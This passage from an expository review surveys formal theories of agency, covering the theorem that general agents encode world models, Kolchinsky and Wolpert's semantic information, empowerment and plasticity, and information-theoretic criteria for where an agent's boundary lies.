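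A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between sequences. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. On every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

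The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. For example, a lever might release food with some probability that only the agent has had a chance to learn. An experimenter tells the agent to pull the lever ten times and aim for either at most r releases or more than r. The agent's first action shows which it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most six releases is about 35%, and the chance of at most seven is about 62%. A perfect agent therefore aims for "more than r" when r is six and switches to "at most r" when r is seven. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the lever's probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, without seeing anyone pull it. More pulls would narrow the range.

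Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole world model, with an error no greater than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P is the true probability. For a probability of 0.7 and a δ of 0.1, the bound is 0.23 at depth 10, 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Even an agent with a δ of 0.9 must encode this probability to within about 0.06 if it can maintain that standard at depth 1,000. Rare events are different. If something happens once in a thousand times, an agent with a δ of 0.1 at depth 100 can be wrong by nearly five times the true probability, so it might as well regard the event as impossible.

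Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that the theorem does not cover, because each agent failed completely at some goals. They trained these agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

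Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, relaxes some of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. An agent that randomises must still learn about the world. If one of two options is impossible, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must still choose the other at least nine times out of ten, so how often it chooses each option reveals what it has learned, even if a single choice may not. The recovered model is less accurate, however, and for these agents δ must be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a narrower range of goals is enough.

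The theorem doesn't apply to most of the simple systems that people argue about. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about "myopic" agents, which pursue only goals that their next action will achieve or fail to achieve. Nobody could recover the transition probabilities from even a perfect myopic agent's behaviour. For example, to get food with one pull, an agent has to know which of two levers is more likely to work, but it needn't know how likely either is. Braitenberg's vehicle and the thermostat each have a single fixed goal, so they also lack the generality that the main theorem requires. A *general* agent may well have to model its environment, but it doesn't follow that every agent must.

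Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An agent that looked up its actions in an enormous table, with a good action listed for every goal and every history, could satisfy the theorem. An experimenter could extract an accurate world model from its choices, although the agent never makes a prediction. Researchers now use the word "model" loosely enough to cover such a case. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply "world model" to learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and that one can regard even a policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model. Barzegar and colleagues require an agent to use its model, so the theorem doesn't establish that general agents meet their definition.

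The assumption that the agent can reach every state from every other means that no state is final, so the agent, unlike a living thing, can fail at a goal but can't die. Its world model covers all the transitions, but the mathematics doesn't distinguish the ones on which the agent's survival would depend.

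## Information a system needs to survive

An agent with a complete world model knows the odds of everything that might happen next, but it needs only some of this knowledge to survive. A bird that forgets where it hid its food may starve, but forgetting the shape of a cloud does it no harm. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to measure the information that matters for survival. They call it semantic information and define it as the syntactic information about its environment that a system needs to go on existing. If the theory works, it links a system's information to what is good or bad for the system itself, which mutual information and transfer entropy do not.

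### Viability and scrambling

The theory begins by dividing the world into a system, X, and its environment, Y. A scientist specifies how likely each combination of their states is at the start, lets the two interact for a time τ, and then measures the system's viability, or how far it still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy for this:

$$V = -H(X_\tau)$$

where X_τ is the system's state at time τ. Viability is therefore high when one can be fairly sure of finding the system in one of a few states. Living things need low entropy because so few arrangements of their atoms are alive. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by about 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ to one.

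High entropy therefore makes survival unlikely. If a system has N possible states and can keep itself going in only n of them, then approximately

$$P(\text{viable}) \le \frac{\log_2 N - H}{\log_2 N - \log_2 n}$$

If a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which 2¹⁰ are viable, and its entropy is 55 bits, its chance of being in a viable state is at most about 50%. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, because the few likely states may all be nonviable.

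Kolchinsky and Wolpert test whether a system's information helps it survive by asking what would happen if someone scrambled the correlations between the system and its environment and changed nothing else. Swapping rocks at random among many fields would not make them crumble any faster over the next year, so whatever information a rock's state carries about its field does practically nothing to help it survive.

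A hurricane lasts only as long as energy flows through it from warm sea to cold air. If someone could swap Caribbean hurricanes between places that all had warm water and cool air, the storms would be in much the same condition an hour later. But if someone moves birds that remember where they hid food in a forest to random surroundings, their memories no longer match the hiding places, and more of them die within the year.

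The *value of information* is the viability that complete scrambling would destroy:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

The survival value of a system's information about its environment is high for birds and close to zero for rocks and hurricanes. It can be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

### The food-seeker

The value of information doesn't show which information matters. Suppose a system has 1,001 bits of information. It needs one of them to survive, because that bit tells it which of two places has food, and the other 1,000 make no difference to its survival.

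To isolate the part that matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider partial scrambling. A *coarse-graining*, φ, sorts the states of the environment into groups. After the scrambling, the system's state can still depend on which group the environment is in, but not on which member of the group. The *amount of semantic information* is the least mutual information that such a scrambling can leave without changing viability:

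$$S = \min_{\varphi}\, I(X;\varphi(Y)) \quad \text{such that} \quad V_\varphi = V_{\text{actual}}$$

*Semantic efficiency* is this amount as a fraction of all the mutual information between system and environment.

They illustrate these measures with a simulated agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, and one unit of food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent knows where the food is, moves towards it, and eats once the food is at most one location away. An agent that doesn't eat dies at step 5, which is when they measure viability.

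With five equally likely locations, the agent has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food. It needs less than this because from location 3 it can already reach food at 2, 3 or 4, and confusing these three costs it nothing. But it has to know if the food is at location 1 or location 5. The best coarse-graining therefore has three groups, {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The information that remains is

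$$0.2\log_2 5 + 0.6\log_2\tfrac{5}{3} + 0.2\log_2 5 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

No other grouping keeps the agent fed with less information. The agent's semantic efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6, and the other 0.95 bits are meaningless as the theory defines the term.

The value of the information comes from the deaths it prevents. Scrambling it completely makes the agent head for a random location. The agent then starves if the food is at 1 and it heads for 3, 4 or 5, or if the food is at 5 and it heads for 1, 2 or 3. This happens in 6 of 25 equally likely cases, or 24%. The model gives death an entropy of 100 bits, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive, so scrambling should reduce viability by about 24 bits. The simulation, which also includes complications such as food that spontaneously decays, gave a loss of about 22.1 bits.

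Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to acquire a bit of information, and the same energy could instead lower the system's entropy by one bit. Dividing the value of the information by the amount the agent holds therefore compares its benefit with the minimum energy needed to acquire it. The ratio is 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't claim that the agent spends only this minimum. Acquiring the information could take more energy, or the energy could come from something else.

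They also simulated an agent that moves away from food. It starves whenever the food is at either end of the row. It would do better with scrambled information, which would sometimes send it toward the food by chance.

| | Moves towards food | Moves away from food |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Amount of semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Semantic efficiency | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
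| Value of information | about 22.1 bits | about −13.7 bits |
| Benefit-to-cost ratio | about 9.5 | about −5.9 |

The amount is the same for both agents because it includes every bit that affects survival, for better or worse.

The theory also assigns each state of the system a *content*, which is the set of probabilities that state gives for the environment once the meaningless correlations are removed. If the food-seeker's target is location 2, the content of that state is that the food is equally likely to be at 2, 3 or 4. The target is more specific than this, but the extra precision doesn't affect whether the food-seeker eats.

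### Stored and observed information

The food-seeker has all its information about the food's location at the start and never revises it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this *stored* semantic information. *Observed* semantic information is what a system picks up over time, as a bacterium does when it repeatedly senses the direction of food and swims that way. To measure it, they scramble the transfer entropy from environment to system at every step, leaving the starting conditions and the system's effects on the environment unchanged.

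Some transfer entropy does not affect survival. Suppose an electrical fuse has a 1% chance of meeting a surge each second, regardless of what happened before, and a surge always blows it. While the fuse is intact, about 0.08 bits pass from the supply to the fuse every second. Scrambling would make the fuse blow at random with the same 1% chance each second, so its average lifetime would not change, and none of the 0.08 bits is semantic. The bacterium's information is different because the bacterium's response to one reading affects where it will be for the next.

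### Semantic information as a measure of agency

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the degree that it has semantic information. *Hybrid Life*, a survey of artificial life research by Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022), attributes to them the weaker claim that autonomous agents will generally have a lot of both stored and observed semantic information. The weaker claim could be true even if something other than semantic information made those systems agents.

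The stronger suggestion is attractive partly because it can be applied without first finding a model inside the system or deciding which of its parts are sensors. It also gives a clear answer for some of the systems that other theorists disagree about. Scrambling a thermostat's temperature readings would make the house uncomfortable, but the thermostat would last about as long as before, so it has hardly any semantic information. Holland's classifier system also has hardly any, since an empty reservoir doesn't destroy it.

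However, the verdict can depend on which kind of semantic information one measures. Suppose a shop keeps ice cubes in a freezer and an equal number of plastic display cubes on a shelf. A cube's material carries 1 bit of information about its location. If someone redistributed the cubes at random, half of the ice would melt, so the cubes have 1 bit of stored semantic information and a semantic efficiency of 1, which is higher than the food-seeker's. Yet the cubes don't do anything with this information, since a shop assistant put them where they would last.

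Measuring observed information gives a more sensible result. A cube already in the right place gets no information from its surroundings that it needs to persist, so its observed semantic information is zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert left open which of their measures is best for identifying agents. The cubes are a good reason to require observed information, at least as part of the test for agency.

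### Meaning without an evolutionary history

The main rival account of biological meaning is *teleosemantics*, which explains a signal's meaning by what the signal was good for in the past. Frogs snap at small black spots because such spots were usually flies, and frogs that snapped at them ate better and left more offspring. On this account, the spot means "fly" because natural selection favoured the response for catching flies.

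Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a theory that also applied to things that had never evolved, such as newly designed organisms and the first chemical precursors of cells. They also wanted meaning to depend on what a system is doing now, not on where it came from. Suppose someone assembled an exact copy of a frog. The copy would need information about flies as much as any other frog does, but teleosemantics implies that its signals don't mean anything yet, because it has no ancestors.

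The two accounts also disagree about a laboratory frog that is fed by hand and sees black spots only on a screen. According to teleosemantics, the spots still mean "fly", and the frog is mistaken when it snaps at them. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account, the frog now has no semantic information about the spots, because scrambling its responses to them would not affect its survival.

Which account is better probably depends on the question. The frog's history explains why it has the response. But if agency is a matter of what a system can do, it would be odd if the copied frog lacked agency until its descendants had undergone natural selection. For this purpose, Kolchinsky and Wolpert seem right to leave history out.

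### A test on a simulated forager

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a more realistic simulation. The simulated forager crosses a two-dimensional field at a constant speed, burns fuel at a constant rate, and dies when its tank is empty. Food appears at random places and decays after a while. When food comes within 4 units, a sensor indicates its direction and the forager heads that way. It collects any food that comes within 1 unit.

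They added noise to the sensor to scramble the forager's information. At a noise level of η, the sensor's direction can be wrong by up to 180η degrees either way, so the sensor is perfect when η is 0 and useless when η is 1. Each sighting of food supplies log₂(1/η) bits, so halving the maximum error adds one bit. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and measured viability as the forager's average lifetime.

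A little noise hardly shortened the forager's life, but beyond a certain threshold its lifetime fell steeply. Geometry explains where the threshold lies. If the food is 4 units away, the forager will still pass within 1 unit of it as long as its heading is wrong by no more than about 14.5 degrees, the angle whose sine is 1/4. With r for the collecting distance and R for the sensing distance, the critical noise level is

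$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\sin^{-1}\frac{r}{R} \approx 0.080$$

which corresponds to about 3.64 bits per sighting. A forager with more information than this never misses food it has detected, and a forager with less sometimes does. Sowinski and colleagues call this the *semantic threshold*. An extra bit lengthened the forager's life most when its information was close to the threshold.

The threshold did not change when the forager moved at a different speed or when three more random kinds of search replaced its straight-line search. This is reassuring but not very surprising, because the formula contains only r and R. If the forager could collect food from 2 units away, it would need only about 2.58 bits.

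The 3.64 bits are not quite the semantic information that Kolchinsky and Wolpert defined. They asked how far one can scramble a system's information without reducing its viability at all. Even slight noise makes the forager's routes a little longer and so reduces its viability. Because a perfect sensor supplies unlimited information, the forager would need infinitely many bits under this strict definition. The threshold gives a finite answer because it ignores small losses. According to Sowinski and colleagues' formula, the detours shorten the forager's life by at most about 4% at the threshold. Anyone applying the theory to a real animal would have to decide how small a loss to ignore.

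### Synthetic cells and other applications

Several groups have since found or looked for semantic information elsewhere. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, report similar thresholds in Daisyworld, a simulated planet on which daisies help regulate the temperature. They also report them in networks of oscillators that influence one another's rhythms, where the threshold depends on how the network is connected.

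The same paper describes a proposed experiment with self-copying molecules in a flow reactor. The lighting would switch between weak green and strong orange, which favour different molecules. If the mixture of molecules retained a trace of the last lighting that helped to predict the next, the population should grow faster. The predicted gain is proportional to the mutual information between one period of lighting and the next.

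Other researchers have applied the theory to synthetic cells, which are microscopic compartments that chemists fill with biological or artificial molecules. Ruzzante, Del Moro and Magarini (2023), in *Synthetic Cells Extract Semantic Information From Their Environment*, simulated a drug-delivering synthetic cell that makes a toxin when it detects a chemical that cancer cells release. Del Moro and Magarini (2024), in *Semantic Information as a Measure of Synthetic Cells’ Knowledge of the Environment*, calculated the observed semantic information in the same scenario. They looked for the smallest amount of information, in bits, that the cell could perceive about its surroundings and still function as well as it does with full perception.

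*Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life* (Stano, 2023) explains that "viability" in this scenario means success in making the toxin, the goal for which someone designed the cell, so neither calculation is about survival. A synthetic cell that never detected a cancer cell would fail at its task but might last just as long. Kolchinsky and Wolpert devised their theory to avoid relying on goals from outside the system, so this application uses their mathematics but not their main idea.

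Stano acknowledges this and says the calculation would be closer to the original theory if viability meant the existence of a self-maintaining synthetic cell, which nobody had built when he wrote.

### Who decides what counts as survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories that start from a goal a scientist has assigned to a system, such as maximising a trader's profits, because the information then has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. But they concede that in their own theory the scientist chooses the viability function. Two later papers, which Kolchinsky co-wrote, make stronger claims. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues deny that anyone imposes it from outside, although they then mention more than one way of defining it.

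In defence of the original theory, Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a viability function has to apply to every physical system, including rocks and galaxies, whereas a goal like profit applies only to some. But the fact that viability applies to every system doesn't mean it matters to the system itself. Every rock has a temperature, but information that kept a rock warm would not therefore mean anything to the rock.

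They also argue that an agent nearly always has to keep existing to achieve anything else. This is a better reason to single out survival, and it is mostly true of agents that have goals, but it doesn't show that a system has any goals.

Their most promising reply is that scientists may be able to derive viability from a system's behavior, perhaps by identifying the states it tends to settle into. A burst cell will not reassemble itself, whatever an observer calls it. If every agent had a natural limit like this, beyond which it could not recover, scientists would discover viability rather than choose it. But so far this is only a suggestion, without a method for doing it. For the forager, Sowinski and colleagues wrote the rule that an empty tank is fatal, much as Holland decided which reservoirs his agents had to fill.

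### Low entropy and identity

Negative entropy is also an imperfect measure of whether something still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros might lose no viability by this measure. A herd of animals that froze to death in the same position would have low entropy too.

Death reduces the food-seeker's viability so much only because the model assigns 100 bits of entropy to being dead. With 10 bits instead, the agent's information would have a value of a few bits at most, which might barely make up for what it takes to acquire. The amount of semantic information would still be 1.37 bits, so it is a more reliable measure than the value.

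Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider other definitions of viability. One is the probability that the system is in a state from which it can still maintain itself. This would deal with both the rhinoceros and the frozen herd if one could list those states. Listing them is easy for the forager, which is alive whenever it has fuel, but far beyond what biologists can do for *E. coli*. Another definition is the system's distance from thermodynamic equilibrium. The usual calculation compares the system with an equilibrium state, but a system that exchanges energy with several surroundings, such as water between a hot plate and cool air, may not have one.

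They add that whether ignoring identity is a fault depends on one's idea of self-maintenance. For a theory of agency it surely is, because an agent that turned into something else would not have maintained itself. One can repair the theory by listing the viable states, but one must then decide what counts as the same system.

### Acting against one's own survival

A firefighter who learns that a child is inside a burning building may go in to rescue the child. The information makes the firefighter more likely to die, so its value in the theory is negative. But acting on it does not make the firefighter less of an agent.

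Kolchinsky and Wolpert can avoid this conclusion by measuring agency by the amount of semantic information, which includes harmful information. They also regard negative values as an advantage of the theory, because philosophers expect a theory of meaning to allow for error. But they say that a system harmed by its information behaves "pathologically" and takes the wrong actions. That description fits the bacterium that swims away from food, but not the firefighter, who has not made a mistake. The agent that avoids food would get the same scores whether it had mistaken the food for poison or was on hunger strike. The theory can therefore account for the meaningful information involved in self-sacrifice, but not for there being a good reason for it.

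Reproduction causes a similar problem. A Pacific salmon finds its home river by smell, spawns there and dies. Bartlett and colleagues count growth and replication, as well as survival, among an organism's goals, and connect semantic information with biologists' work on the *fitness value of information*. Suppose a plant produces some seeds that grow only in wet years and others that grow only in dry years, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. Without a forecast, the plant's best long-term strategy is to produce equal numbers of each, which wastes half the seeds every year. A perfect forecast carries 1 bit and doubles the plant's best growth rate. A forecast that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits and multiplies the rate without a forecast by 2⁰·⁵³, or about 1.44.

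This extension covers the salmon, though the information now benefits a lineage rather than the individual fish. It doesn't cover a firefighter who saves somebody else's child.

Most human actions have little to do with survival or reproduction. Someone who sees a friend across the street and waves is using information to guide an intentional action, but scrambling that information would not shorten her life. That information is therefore meaningless in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's terms. They can still count her as an agent, since she needs plenty of other information to stay alive. But if her agency consists in having information she needs, it is unclear why waving counts as exercising it.

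### Boundaries and timescales

The scientist also has to choose how long to wait before measuring viability, and this choice can greatly affect the measured value of information. In the food-seeker model, no agent has starved by step 4, so the information would seem to have very little value. Because the model contains only one unit of food and a full agent lasts five steps, even the well-informed agents are dead by step 10, and the value has disappeared again.

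Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that the timescale should suit the system. For humans, they suggest anything from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years. This seems fair, because some information helps within a second and some only over a lifetime. A scientist can report results for several timescales, and none of them has to be the correct one.

A harder problem is that a system's semantic information depends on where its boundary is drawn. A thermostat on its own has almost none, but a house that includes a thermostat may have some, because the pipes could freeze and burst if the heating came on at random. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic person's blood glucose and delivers insulin. This information is internal if the system is the person and the device together, but it is in the environment if the system is the person alone, even though it keeps her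 alive.

To make these choices less subjective, Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the boundaries, timescales and starting conditions that give the most semantic information. They left this search for future work. It might detect agents automatically, but maximising semantic information probably would not find the right boundaries. A hundred birds that live in separate forests and never meet together have a hundred times as much semantic information as one bird, so the search would choose all hundred as a single agent. Maximising semantic efficiency would not help, because it is the same for the hundred birds as for one. The search would need another criterion for picking out the individual bird.

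## Control over the environment and the boundary of the agent

Suppose a camera on a warehouse wall runs a program that labels each image "person", "forklift" or "cat", and nobody reads the labels. The camera processes information, perhaps very accurately, but it doesn't act on anything, so few people would call it an agent. If an engineer made the "person" label open a door in the camera's view, the labels would affect what the camera records next. The camera would still process images exactly as before, so any agency it gained would come from its new control over its surroundings.

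### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of this control. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information a system's actions can send to its own later sensor states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it as

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t;\,S_{t+1})$$

where A_t is the action at time t, S_{t+1} is what the system senses next, and the maximum covers every possible way of choosing among the actions. The unconnected camera has an empowerment of zero, because the next image is the same whichever label it produces. With the door connected, it can have up to 1 bit.

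In a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the system can reach. Salge and colleagues describe an agent in a grid maze that senses its own location and can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. If it tries to walk into a wall, it stays where it is.

- In the open, the five actions lead to five different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.
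- Against one wall, it can reach four squares, which gives 2 bits.
- In a corner, it can reach three, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

The corner also shows why the definition takes a maximum. Three of the five actions have the same result there, so an agent that chose all five equally often would send only about 1.37 bits, while one that made the three outcomes equally likely would send about 1.58. The measure also extends to longer plans. With two steps, the agent has 25 sequences of actions but can reach only 13 squares from the open, which gives an empowerment of about 3.70 bits, or 6 squares from a corner, which gives about 2.58 bits.

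An agent's effects count toward its empowerment only if it can sense them. If the agent in the maze could sense only how far north it was, its empowerment in the open would fall to 1.58 bits, although it could still move in every direction. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines a mathematical "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state an agent seeks to control.

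Empowerment must also measure causal effects, so Salge and colleagues calculate it from what happens when someone sets the action from outside, not from correlations in the system's ordinary behaviour.

Knowledge can increase control. Suppose turning a tap left gives hot water in half of a town's hotels and cold water in the other half. A guest who doesn't know which kind of hotel she is in can't reliably choose the temperature, and her empowerment is zero. If she knows, it is 1 bit. This is one reason to expect capable agents to model their environment, even if a model isn't part of what makes them agents.

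Salge and colleagues hypothesise that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. Death counts as zero empowerment, so such an organism would avoid dying without needing a separate rule. They say the evidence is not yet conclusive, and they point out that an empowerment-maximiser won't seek a goal that lies in a state with low empowerment. If the only food in the maze were in a corner, it would have no reason to go there. People often give up options to achieve something, as a student does when she shuts herself in a library to finish a thesis, and this doesn't make them worse agents.

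A more basic limitation is that empowerment measures what a system's body and situation allow it to do. The calculation treats the actions as free to vary and leaves out whatever selects them. A robot that sits in the middle of the maze forever has the same empowerment as one that is about to explore it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one. But filling the tank of a parked car doesn't make it any more of an agent, because something still has to use the options that the fuel provides.

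### Plasticity

The missing part may be that an agent's actions depend on what it observes. Abel and colleagues measure this dependence with a quantity they call plasticity. For a system that produces actions A₁, A₂ and so on, and receives observations O₁, O₂ and so on, the basic quantity is

$$I(O \to A) = \sum_i I(O_{1:i-1};\,A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the observations so far help predict the next action, beyond what can be predicted from earlier actions. The sum is close to transfer entropy added up over time. Plasticity is the largest value of this sum across the chosen environments. A system that always does the same thing or follows a fixed schedule has a plasticity of zero.

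Abel and colleagues define empowerment by swapping the roles of actions and observations in their definition of plasticity, so it measures how much actions influence observations. An agent's plasticity is therefore the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, Bob observes Alice's actions, so her influence over him and his responsiveness to her are the same quantity. More chips give Alice more possible bets, which increases both her empowerment and how plastic Bob can be.

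They also prove that the two quantities limit each other. Over the same T steps,

$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le T \times \min(\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|,\ \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|)$$

where |𝒜| and |𝒪| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. The reason is that the two flows of information add up to the total mutual information between the sequence of actions and the sequence of observations. That total can't exceed the entropy of either sequence.

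Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in its own room. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light at each step. The mouse can learn 1 bit per step there but has no control. In the room at the far right, the mouse controls the light completely, so the light gives it no new information. If the lever in a room between them sets the light half of the time and a coin toss sets it the other half, the light matches the mouse's choice 75% of the time. This gives the mouse about 0.19 bits of control per step and leaves at most 0.81 bits for plasticity.

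The trade-off applies only within a single stretch of time. A mouse can watch the light on the left for a while, then go right and use the lever. Abel and colleagues expect agents to alternate in this way.

They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. This excludes the unconnected camera, whose labels depend on its input but affect nothing. It also excludes a garden sprinkler that turns on at random times and wets a moisture sensor whose readings don't affect the sprinkler. But the proposal has two odd consequences.

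One problem is that if a system passes the test, its environment must pass too, because each one's plasticity is the other's empowerment. That is the right result for Alice and Bob, but it also makes a room an agent whenever its thermostat is one, and it counts two jostled pendulum clocks on a wall as a pair of agents. Some theorists avoid this by requiring that the agent regulate the interaction and the environment not do so.

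Abel and colleagues point out that no agent has any plasticity in a fully deterministic environment, because the environment could not have behaved differently. They suggest measuring the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead. By the same reasoning, a deterministic controller has no empowerment if one considers only that controller. Its past observations already fix its next action, so the action adds no information about what happens next. By this measure, an ordinary thermostat doesn't control the temperature. Salge and colleagues instead consider what would happen if the switch were in the other position. The thermostat then does have control, but the result depends only on the switch and the room, not on the thermostat's rule.

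### Finding the boundary

Calculating empowerment or plasticity requires first deciding where the system ends and its environment begins. Kolchinsky and Wolpert hoped to find that boundary by maximising semantic information, but their method would have grouped a hundred separate birds into one agent. Biehl (2018) argues in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that entities have to be identified first, because attributing a series of actions to an agent requires knowing which thing at a later time is the same agent.

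Biehl proposes that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, half a cat is much rarer than a whole one, so seeing the front half is good evidence that the back half is there. He notes that soap bubbles also fit this definition and concludes that not every entity is an agent.

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, start from a similar problem. They imagine visitors to an exoplanet who want to identify the individuals there without knowing what kind of life to expect. Their answer is that an individual carries information about itself from its past into its future. If S is the candidate system, E is its environment and n numbers the time steps, they measure this in two ways:

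$$A^* = I(S_{n+1};S_n), \qquad A = I(S_{n+1};S_n \mid E_n)$$

The first, A\*, is how well the system's present state predicts its next one. The second, A, is how much the system's present state adds to the prediction for someone who already knows the state of the environment. They also measure *non-closure*, or nC, which is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the state of the system. Some simple cases show how the three differ, with each system equally likely to be in either of two states:

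| System | What determines its next state | A\* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stone painted red or blue | Its present colour | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A weathervane in a wind that changes at random | The wind | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| A lamp whose switch someone flips if a coin lands heads | Its present state and the coin together | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A flower whose internal clock keeps time with the sun | Its own clock | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

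The flower scores zero on A only because anyone who knows whether it is day or night already knows what the flower will do. Krakauer and colleagues find this case interesting because the flower has information about its environment but doesn't need any more from it. The stone scores as well as anything can, even though it is not an organism. They accept that more is needed to distinguish organisms from other physical things, and suggest mechanisms that monitor internal states and correct deviations.

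One proposed way to find a boundary is to add variables to the system one at a time and stop when the larger system is no better at predicting its own future. Including an animal's metabolism along with its muscles should improve the prediction, while including a second animal's limbs should not. Testing every possible boundary is impractical for most systems. According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred ants.

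However, a search that relied on prediction alone would expand past the right boundary. Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither A\* nor A ever falls when the system grows. A second bird in a distant forest adds all of its self-prediction to the total, so this search would also end up with a hundred birds. Krakauer and colleagues suggest checking non-closure at the same time, which helps. Adding a wing to the rest of a bird should reduce non-closure, because influences that used to come from outside are now internal. Adding an unrelated bird brings in that bird's dependence on its own surroundings without making any outside influence internal, so non-closure stays the same or rises.

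### An ant and its colony

Ants are a hard case for any account of boundaries because either the ant or the colony can be regarded as the individual. Most worker ants don't reproduce, and the colony persists through the combined activity of reproducing and non-reproducing ants. Krakauer and colleagues don't think one has to choose between the ant and the colony, because in their theory individuality comes in degrees and individuals can contain other individuals.

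An imaginary colony of two ants shows how this could work. If either ant is out foraging this hour, exactly one will be out in the next hour, and a coin toss decides which. If neither is out, both stay in. The colony therefore stays either active or inactive, and we assume the two are equally likely. The current state of the whole colony gives 1 bit of information about its next state. The current state of one ant gives only about 0.07 bits about its own next state, because an ant that is out now is equally likely to be in or out next hour, and an ant that is in may belong to an active or an inactive colony.

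An ant's own state gives more information, about 0.24 bits, to someone who also knows what the other ant is doing. For example, if the other ant is in, this ant's location reveals whether the colony is active. Krakauer and colleagues say that in cases like this, where A is greater than A\*, the system and environment jointly determine the future. In their 2014 text, they expect a colony to have a high value of A\* − A, which seems to be a slip, since the difference is negative in such cases. The published version, *The information theory of individuality*, uses A\* for "organismal" individuality and A for "colonial" individuality, which fits the formulas better.

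Real ants are much more predictable than the imaginary ones, at least over short periods. A worker carrying a leaf now will probably still be carrying it in ten seconds, whatever her nestmates do. After several years the worker will have died, and only the colony will still have a state to predict. Under the theory, both can therefore count as individuals, but on different timescales. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the same approach to groups of species, using the size of each population as the state.

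Larissa Albantakis and her colleagues use a different test, which comes from Tononi's theory of consciousness. Baltieri and colleagues explain integrated information as the cause-effect power of a whole that cannot be reduced to that of its parts. The test is to divide the system in two, in theory, where the cut does the least damage, and compare how the pieces affect their own future with how the whole did. If the cut makes no difference, the pieces count as two separate systems. Albantakis and Tononi used the idea in 2015 to define where an agent is in space, and Albantakis and others later applied it to how an agent continues through time.

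This test excludes the hundred birds, since separating birds that never meet changes nothing. It would also exclude the program in the camera if signals there only run forwards, because later stages would never affect earlier ones. The two imaginary ants pass, because they have 1 bit of self-prediction together, while their separate amounts add up to about 0.15 bits. Roughly 0.85 bits therefore belong only to the pair. This calculation is simplified. The theory itself considers what would happen if someone put the system into each of its possible states, so it tests for causes rather than correlations.

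The two theories could disagree about real ants. When systems overlap, standard integrated information theory counts only the one with the most integrated information as an individual. The cells in an ant's brain affect one another far more densely than ants do through touch and scent, so the ant would probably count as the individual rather than the colony, though the calculation is much too large to carry out. Suppose the ants evolved such rapid communication that the colony became more integrated than any ant. Each ant would stop being an individual, even if nothing inside it had changed and it still found its way home as before. That is hard to accept if individuality is supposed to be a condition of agency. Krakauer and colleagues avoid this result by allowing both the ant and the colony to be individuals.

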